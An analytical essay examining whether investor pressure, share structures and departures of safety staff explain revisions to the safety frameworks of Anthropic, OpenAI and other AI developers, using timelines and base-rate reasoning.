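- Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes.

Amazon and Google would together own about 28% of Anthropic but would ordinarily have no say in who runs it. If most of the founders could not agree on how to use their special share, its votes would divide in the same proportions as the public's, so the majority of public shareholders would decide the outcome (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders lose the special share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

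The Information reports that Anthropic designed its founders' supervoting power to protect them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*) and had to ask existing shareholders to approve the arrangement (*Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). Investors who wanted to dictate safety policy would have had good reason to refuse.

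But Anthropic's founders are investors too. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $16.8 billion to $18.7 billion at the prices Anthropic estimated before the sale. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave more than $3 billion. Founders who are protected from other shareholders therefore still have a financial interest in growth. The company also still needs new capital, and planned to raise about $56 billion to $63 billion from the shares it sold itself.

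The trust is meant to be free of such interests, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Employees who join a competitor can lose the shares that give them this vote.

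### More power for the trust

On 29 April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.2 of the RSP, which gave the trust more influence over external reviews. The trust may now ask for one of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. The new version also formally requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly, which was already its practice.

Version 3.2 is evidence against the idea that investors were steadily loosening the policy. It let people with no stake in Anthropic's profits choose who examines the company's risks. Anthropic was probably drafting its share filing when it issued this version, since it announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft (Anthropic, 2026). If it had mainly wanted to reassure profit-seeking investors, it would have had little reason to make this change.

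The concession was fairly small, though. An outside review can embarrass Anthropic or delay its staff, but none of the new powers lets the trust block a model. The trust's power to elect most of the directors matters more, and it predates version 3.2. Stronger oversight may also appeal to investors who worry about scandals.

Other revisions came close to financial events. Anthropic issued RSP 3.0 twelve days after announcing its $30 billion funding round, version 3.1 two days after the Broadcom agreement took effect, and version 3.3 six days before it announced the draft filing. This timing is weak evidence of a link, because Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July. A date chosen at random from the period between six days before the first version and six days after the last had a 44% chance (65 days out of 147) of falling within six days of a revision.

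The changes in these versions give little support to a financial explanation. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mainly reworded thresholds. Version 3.4, issued five weeks after the draft filing, fits that explanation better. It reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted risk reports, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to limit who sees confidential information. This connection is only a guess based on the version's date and subject.

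### Developers inside a larger company

Google owns Google DeepMind, so DeepMind does not have to persuade outside investors to pay for its next model. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Elon Musk controlled xAI when it published its framework in August 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

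In these companies, an executive could change a safety framework for commercial reasons without negotiating with anyone outside. For example, a parent company might want its AI models in its search engine, social network or cars by a certain date, and ask for a change to the framework to meet it. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of such a request, and none has become public for the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

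The frameworks' texts still help test whether dependence on investors leads developers to loosen them. Google and Meta could pay for AI development out of very profitable businesses, yet in February 2025 the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta made at least as much allowance for competitors as OpenAI's did two months later. A developer can therefore write such an exception without depending on investors. Competition for customers, which all these companies face, is a simpler explanation.

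Ownership may explain more about how firm a framework is than about why particular amendments are made. xAI's vague thresholds, for instance, might reflect Musk's preferences, but nobody outside the company can tell whether he chose the wording, approved it or ignored it.

### Would investors reject costly safety rules?

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that policies like the RSP "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In Gallagher's summary, they reason that developing the most capable models costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and compute providers who supply the money will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, a developer founded to pursue safety must behave much like any other profit-seeking company or lose the resources it needs to stay among the leaders.

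Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment nineteen months later fits this prediction, and Karnofsky's worry about "business pain" shows that its leaders considered the commercial harm. But the prediction would also have come true if investors had been indifferent, because a developer that fears losing its technical lead or its influence over safety has the same reason to abandon the commitment. The claim about funders would need support from a case in which a backer threatened to withhold money or compute over a safety rule, and no such case is known.

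Anthropic did acknowledge the conflict to investors, saying in its October filing that its success depended largely on having the best models and that the models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz read the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except to admit outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next training run.

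The same filing gives financial reasons to be careful. Anthropic courts business customers partly by presenting itself as the responsible developer, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and a few large customers account for much of its revenue. Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any company's model could damage the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that "no single insurer" might be able to cover a catastrophe, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry. A shareholder who understood these risks would want some safeguards, though perhaps not as many as the public would, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

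Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors room to spend money on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value the shares less, though those who bought them anyway knew about the duty.

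The first public test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. A rise of that size would add about $1.2 billion to each founder's holding, based on the midpoint of the price range estimated before the sale. A strict reading of Hermle and Leicht's argument would instead predict that investors would punish the company for slowing down.

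The rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors liked the delay itself. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have taken that as a sign of its technical strength. Amodei's essay also called for rules that would slow rivals, which buyers may have welcomed. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to show how much they normally moved in a day, and an opening price may not last until the evening.

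Even if the delay did cause the rise, six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that is still selling its existing models. Investors might welcome a short delay that makes an accident less likely, but still sell their shares if Anthropic promised to pause for as long as its safeguards took to be ready. Their reaction in November also doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders expected investors to accept in February, when the company gave up that promise and was still private.

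## Do changes follow the departure of safety staff?

Pressure from rivals, investors or politicians changes a safety framework only if someone inside the company proposes a revision and the colleagues who could object don't block it. Some of those colleagues may have left by then. Since 2024, OpenAI has lost or reassigned most of the people who led its safety work, and critics often link these moves to its policy changes.

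### How a departure could be linked to a revision

A departure may remove someone who would have resisted a change. If so, the revision should come afterwards, with enough time in between for drafting, and should loosen a rule that the person wrote or defended.

Someone may also leave because they know a revision is coming. In that case, the company is probably already drafting the new text when they leave, and they may publicly object to it.

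A wider reorganisation, for instance when a company prepares to sell shares, may instead cause both the departures and the revision. In that case, staff who don't work on safety should leave in the same months, and the revision may make the framework stricter or looser.

A company can also forget why it had a rule. The departure of someone who knows about a promise matters more when few others do. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that details about safety were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

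### OpenAI before the April 2025 revision

OpenAI's best-known safety departures began in May 2024, five months after it published the first Preparedness Framework. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who left the same month, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team.

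By August, about 16 of roughly 30 OpenAI employees working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left, said the exits were not coordinated. OpenAI left its framework unchanged for another eight months, which suggests it had not only been waiting for its internal critics to leave before loosening it.

Aleksander Mądry had a closer connection to the framework, because he led the Preparedness team. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who was "empowered at all". Nine months after his move, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. This could be because Mądry was no longer there to defend the category, but there is no public evidence that he wanted to keep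 it, and a lot else happened in those nine months.

His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced on 14 April 2025 that he had left the post three weeks earlier and was now an "intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete asked OpenAI about the move the next day, and the company published its new framework shortly afterwards. The sequence is probably less suspicious than it looks. OpenAI had already said that a revision was coming, and the launch of o3 a day after publication explains the date better than a journalist's question. A spokesperson said that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the revision, so he may just have changed jobs when the work was nearly finished.

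OpenAI was reorganising its safety work at the same time. It had put decisions about risk under the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews changes to the framework. Sandhini Agarwal had chaired it for about two months, and its leaders were to serve one-year terms. Other teams took over parts of the preparedness work. The new text described the committee's role, so the reorganisation affected what OpenAI wrote.

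Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He had noticed that OpenAI no longer promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for risky subjects such as bioengineering, unless it planned to release the models' weights. Someone with Adler's knowledge who still worked at OpenAI might have raised this before publication, although current staff may have done so and been overruled.

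### The summer of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this routine restructuring, Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. The team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. It had no obvious role in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI announced no revision to the framework for six months afterward.

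The July changes affected staff who worked on the framework. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left after OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke's work included the tests required by the framework. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

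Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, resigned the same week. He told colleagues that no single incident led to his decision, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Agarwal also left in July, but if OpenAI kept to one-year terms, she had stopped chairing the Safety Advisory Group months earlier.

At the end of the month, OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts differ more over whether this arrangement still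 counts as a team than over who does the work. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would make the framework stricter, in response to the Hugging Face break-in and the test results on Astra. It did so even though several people who might have resisted a looser version had already left.

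OpenAI was clearly changing much more than its safety staff, and this wider reorganisation explains the departures better. Fortune (2026) lists executives from video, science, business products and sales who left that year. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executive departures by August. One of Axios' sources described the latest exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, though that may be unfair to the individuals.

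The reorganisation could still influence the new framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports critics' argument that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product. Chen argues that such a team has a say in decisions earlier. If the critics are right, a company can weaken resistance to looser rules by changing whom its safety staff report to, even if none of them leave.

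### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

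The researchers described their dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

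Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have a legitimate confidentiality rule and still enforce it more harshly against people who cause trouble.

The dismissals came more than seven weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, so they did not prompt it. They could still affect its content if, as the three dismissed employees feared in a letter, the company's messages about their firing had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. The company remained willing to work with METR, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists among the evaluators for the November pilot.

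### An exit and an arrival at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the company issued RSP 3.0. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he wanted work that better reflected his values. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, not only AI. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to act on one's values, including at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

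After the revision, City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* repeated, without naming a source, a report that Anthropic's changes to its safety policy had partly driven Sharma's exit. This is possible, since Anthropic had been preparing the new policy for a year and a senior safety researcher could easily have known about it. But Sharma's complaint about pressure was general enough to apply to many other decisions.

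His exit is a poor explanation for the revision. The new policy was nearly finished when he left, and people who had made or defended the pause commitment were still at Anthropic when the company dropped it. Dario Amodei had been chief executive since before the first RSP, and Evan Hubinger, who had defended the old policy, stayed and accepted the change.

Anthropic has also changed its Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, when the company announced RSP 2.0 in October 2024. Anthropic had probably written most of that version under McCandlish, so the handover does not explain it. Kaplan was still at Anthropic sixteen months later and defended RSP 3.0.

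Holden Karnofsky's arrival at Anthropic mattered more than the departures. He began arguing for the rewrite soon after joining full-time and went on to lead it, and no departure at any developer is as clearly connected to a revision. But he needed the agreement of leaders who had been there from the start, and Anthropic's fear of falling behind did not depend on him. Without him, the company might still have dropped the pause commitment, but perhaps later and with different reports and goals in its place.

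Safety frameworks do not always change when new leaders take over. OpenAI did not revise its Preparedness Framework during the roughly five months that Scandinaro ran preparedness, though it did publish the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for regulators.

Departures can also come before stricter behaviour. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company delayed training its next model and did not amend its RSP.

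### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less to compare at the other developers. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, according to Fortune. That was about four months after the company revised its framework in April, so his departure could not have enabled that revision.

Senior staff at xAI left in the same week as Sharma. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports at least four prominent exits across xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic that week. Anthropic then issued RSP 3.0, while OpenAI kept its framework. xAI had already published its draft and full framework in 2025. Meta published its first framework by the Seoul deadline, which explains the timing without any change of staff.

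### Is there more to it than high turnover?

OpenAI loses people so quickly that almost any revision will follow somebody's departure. In October 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors (17%) still worked there. A company that loses 30% of its staff each year would keep the same share after five years. If ten safety leaders left at that rate, independently of one another, the chance of losing at least one in any three months would be 59%.

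**Changes among OpenAI's safety leaders and researchers, and the wait for a framework revision or an announcement of one**

| Date | What happened | Time until the next revision or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leike and Sutskever leave | 11 months |
| July 2024 | Mądry moves to other work | 9 months |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, alignment lead, leaves for Anthropic | 8 months |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, adviser on readiness for advanced AI, leaves | 6 months |
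| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, safety lead, leaves | 5 months |
| March 2025 | Candela moves to other work | 3 weeks |
| About October 2025 | Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, leaves | 10 months |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal leave; Scandinaro moves to other work | 3 to 6 weeks |
| August 2026 | Press reports that Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, has left | About a week |
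| October 2026 | OpenAI fires three researchers | None listed by 9 November |

In 22 of the 30 months the table covers, at least one of these changes had occurred in that month or the two before it, so a revision in a random month had a 73% chance of seeming to follow one. OpenAI published one revision in this period and announced another. Both seemed to follow one of these changes, but the chance of that happening by coincidence was 54% (0.73²), so it is little evidence of a connection.

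Changes in who led preparedness are rarer, and the timing is more striking. Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro each left the post in a different year. Only six of the 30 months were the month of such a change or the month after, yet both the April 2025 revision and the August 2026 announcement fell in those six. Two random dates would both fall in those months 4% of the time (0.2²). As with the eight days before Opus 4, choosing the period after seeing the dates makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

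The staffing changes and the framework changes are probably connected, but that doesn't show that OpenAI removed people who were obstructing it. Candela helped write the revision that followed his move, and Scandinaro moved during a company-wide reorganisation, just before an announcement that OpenAI had urgent reasons to make. Companies tend to change a policy and the people who run it at about the same time. Gizmodo likewise found no direct evidence that OpenAI parted with Heidecke to weaken safety procedures and release products faster.

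The departures may have affected the frameworks in ways that the dates don't show. A company that keeps losing experienced safety staff has fewer people who remember what it promised and can notice when a draft leaves something out. Mądry's move is the most plausible case of a framework losing a defender, and the 2024 departures together may have made it easier for OpenAI to narrow its framework in April 2025. To establish that, someone who worked on the revision would have to say what colleagues argued about and who was no longer there to object.
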